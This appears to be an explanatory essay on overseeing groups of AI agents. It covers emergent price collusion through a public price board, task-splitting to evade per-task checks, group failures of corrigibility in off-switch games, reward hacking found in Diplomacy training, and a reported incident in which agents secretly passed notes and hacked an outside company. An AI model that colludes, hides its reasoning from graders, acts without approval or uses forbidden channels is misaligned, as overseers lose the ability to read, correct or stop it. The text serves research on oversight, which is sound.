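Agents can coordinate against people's interests even if nobody has trained them to. Anthropic had three to eight agents play sellers in a pricing game, each with the same wholesale price and the goal of maximizing its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes prices down towards cost.

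When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round, when one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

A seller that expects retaliation has a reason not to undercut the others. Suppose four sellers pay 10 dollars per unit and share 100 sales per round equally when their prices are the same. At a price of 15 dollars, each earns 125 dollars per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 dollars gets all the sales and earns 499 dollars in that round, but if the others then cut their prices to 10 dollars for good, it earns nothing afterwards. It would have earned 625 dollars over five rounds if all four had kept their prices at 15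 dollars. A public board makes retaliation easier because every seller can see a price cut.

Matching prices don't prove collusion, since competing sellers with equal costs could also arrive at the same price. The important difference is how far that price stays above cost. But if the agents coordinate through prices alone, a supervisor who reads only their messages would have nothing to read.

Nobody trained these agents to collude or gave them a protocol for it, so the result isn't evidence against learned coordination specifically. It does show that banning communication has limits. A market designer could hide competitors' prices from the sellers for a while, but that would be difficult if customers need to see those prices. Someone would still have to monitor the prices.

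### When safe agents make an unsafe group

Price-fixing takes more than one agent. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call a system's behaviour emergent when nobody can deduce it from the separate parts. Testing each agent alone can therefore miss price-fixing.

People can also exploit this. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate subagents. Checks on the individual tasks did not detect the campaign. Designed coordination gave no protection here because the attackers were the ones who designed it. A supervisor needs to see the whole plan as well as each agent's part of it.

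A group can also fail to use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents two options to choose between, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Likewise, a person who reads only a team's conclusion may never learn that one member found a serious problem. A protocol could require every agent to send the supervisor any important fact that the others haven't mentioned.

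A group of agents may not accept correction even if each agent in it would. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), one reason an agent might do so is that it knows it could be wrong about what people want.

Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of costing them 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and a person always makes the right decision, the result is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so it should wait. If the person is right only with probability $q$, waiting is worth

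$$10\,(0.6q - 0.4(1-q)) = 10q - 4$$

This is more than 2 when $q$ is above 60%, so the agent has a reason to wait only if it thinks the person's judgement is good enough.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether agents that would wait alone also wait as a group. They illustrate the problem with two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea internet cables. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or switch off. The first number in each cell is system A's payoff and the second is system B's:

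| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so A is corrigible alone. The same is true of B. If both are on, both waiting is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Both acting is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting is an equilibrium and every agent is at least as well off waiting in every equilibrium, so this group fails the second condition.

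Both systems do better if both wait for approval, so the table doesn't imply that they will act without it. If A expects B to act with probability $p$, acting is worth $4 - p$ to A and waiting is worth $6 - 4p$, so A should act only if $p$ is above two thirds. The danger is that each system comes to expect the other to act, perhaps because the countries don't trust each other.

Competition isn't necessary for the problem to arise. In the formal model of Agrawal and colleagues, the agents and the human all receive the same payoff. An agent's estimate of what its action is worth follows a normal distribution with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how often the human makes mistakes. A single agent waits when

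$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The agent is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human is more reliable. Agrawal and colleagues proved that agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together if the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone. They call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail when the value of both acting differs from that sum.

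For example, take two agents with $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The limit is 2, so each would wait if alone. Suppose acting together produces an extra benefit of 2. If one agent acts, the other's action adds 3 on average, which is above the limit, so the other prefers to act too. Both acting without approval is then an equilibrium, although the agents have no conflict of interest.

This example depends on the human making mistakes. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting in the formal model, however the two actions combine. The model also assumes that agents calculate their best choice, which language models may not do. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies particular games where agents can ask a human for supervision, and works out what an agent facing an adversary must believe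 for asking to be its best choice. So a group can be corrigible, but its developers have to check the group and not just each member.

A protocol doesn't have to rely on the agents' preferences. If software blocks both actions until a person approves them, the protocol works even if the agents would rather act, as long as they can't get around the software. One company can do this for its own agents, but the two countries would first have to agree on who controls the block.

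### Training agents to stay readable

Defenders of training can reply that people choose the reward and can include readability in it. After each company report, someone outside the team could read the messages and answer questions about what the agents did and why. The team would get a higher reward the more questions that person got right. Developers could also leave messages out of the token penalty, which would reduce the pressure to shorten them.

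Human readers are too slow to grade every attempt, so a language model would probably have to grade most of them. But it might understand abbreviations that people can't, as the agents in the July incident seemed to understand each other's. Anderson also warns that adding a grader to catch bad behaviour can teach agents to hide it better if the behaviour still earns a high reward. Using a grader from a different model family would reduce the problem with abbreviations, and people could check a sample of its judgements. Neither measure guarantees that a readable message gives the agent's real reason for acting.

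Training could also reduce deference. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions. It is hard to do this without making agents stubborn. In the experiment with incompatible instructions, agents that kept to their own tasks sabotaged each other, and Anderson warns that agents trained to resist exploitation by others may also become harder to correct. Agents have to learn whose instructions count, and people have to decide that before they can reward agents for following the right ones.

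### Studying behaviour after training

Researchers can also look for unwanted habits after training. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in 6,400 game records from two training runs on Diplomacy, a board game where seven players negotiate, make alliances and sometimes betray each other. Only one of the runs improved the model's play.

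Researchers used two methods to find out how the model's behaviour had changed during training. In one, a language model summarized the games and suggested patterns. In the other, a separate network tagged passages with features, such as a certain tone or type of request, and software looked for features that became more or less common. Another model then grouped related features into broader patterns, including asking questions to gather intelligence, correcting mistakes mid-thought and speaking as Napoleon.

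Yan and colleagues also found a form of reward hacking in which habits spread from actions that earned reward to similar actions that didn't. This finding resembles OpenAI's explanation of how collaboration spread to settings without the official tool, though it comes from a different model and a competitive game.

To test the patterns, the researchers showed an AI judge two passages and asked which came from later in training. They then checked whether describing a pattern to the judge improved its answers:

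| Source of the pattern | Experts' rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Patterns that significantly improved the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a language model | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |

Three developers of the game environment gave the summaries the highest rating for helpfulness, yet few of the summaries' patterns helped the judge. In a further study, some explanations that seemed helpful may even have worsened people's understanding. Plausible accounts of what agents have learned therefore need testing before a supervisor relies on them. Some of the patterns were still useful, since adding findings to an untrained agent's prompt raised its game score by 14.2%.

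The study supports the reply that people can learn something about trained behaviour without reading every record. But the researchers had the complete records and plenty of time, and didn't have to stop an agent mid-task. OpenAI's review of its training runs had the same limitation, since OpenAI found the rise in serious unauthorized communication only after the break-in.

### Who is responsible

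Finding the agent that made a mistake doesn't settle who should answer for it. An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so a person or organization has to be responsible for its work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine how this changes when agents from different organizations work together. They wrote the report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026, and they distinguish three situations:

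| Situation | Who makes the rules | What this means for the company report |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization, which controls every agent | The research firm can read every log and stop every agent |
| Federated governance | Several organizations, under rules they have agreed | The firm can stop its own agents but needs the legal firm's help to inspect or stop the legal agent |
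| Open environment | No central authority | The firm may not know who runs an agent that it hires |

Responsibility is simplest to assign when one organization is in charge. The research firm chose the models, the tools and the limits, so it should answer to the client for a false accusation of fraud even if nobody at the firm foresaw it. A protocol can record which employee approved the accusation. If the agents were trained jointly, the firm may find it harder to tell which decision caused the mistake, but it is still responsible because it chose to use them.

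However, even a single organization can lose track of its agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI controlled the agents, but it needed information from the victim to understand what they had done.

When several organizations are involved, they have to agree beforehand on who is responsible. If the legal agent reports a settlement that never happened, the research firm can stop sending it tasks, but A2A doesn't give the firm access to the agent's reasoning or memory. A shared message format helps the firms trace the mistake, but it doesn't determine who pays for it. A contract could specify that, and could also require both firms to keep logs and name a person who can halt the work at any hour.

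In an open environment, there may be no contract and no one to call. Reid and colleagues conclude that control then depends increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action, such as standards for identifying agents. They also identify risks that no existing organization can manage. Identity standards would help the research firm find out who runs an agent, but someone would still need the authority to make them stop it.

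### Tests of oversight

Researchers could compare oversight directly by giving four teams the same models, tools and tasks. One team would follow a written protocol. The other three would learn to coordinate, one without a token penalty, one with it, and one with both the penalty and a reward for readable messages. The researchers would then test three things:

- **Reading:** They plant a mistake, such as a false revenue figure, and give people who haven't seen the team before one hour with the logs. They measure how often those people find the mistake and correctly predict what the agents will do next.
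- **Stopping:** A person orders a halt at a random moment. The researchers count the actions that agents take afterwards and check whether any agent passes its work to another.
- **Answering:** Outsiders receive the logs of a failed job and have to identify the decision that caused the failure and the person responsible for that part of the work.

If people understood the third trained team's messages as well as the protocol team's, and could stop it as quickly, the case for design on oversight grounds would be much weaker. If only the team with the token penalty became harder to read, developers could fix the reward and keep the training. If people couldn't follow any of the trained teams, they would have a strong reason to require fixed messages for important decisions, even if the agents performed somewhat worse.

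A separate experiment could test OpenAI's explanation of the July incident. Developers would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one would practise working with other agents. Agents running on each copy would then do separate tasks in a sealed test environment containing a harmless communication channel that their instructions forbid them to use. If 2% of agents without the collaboration training used the channel and 6% of agents with it did, the developers would need roughly 380 independent runs of each copy to detect the difference reliably. They should also repeat the training several times, because a single pair of models could differ by chance.
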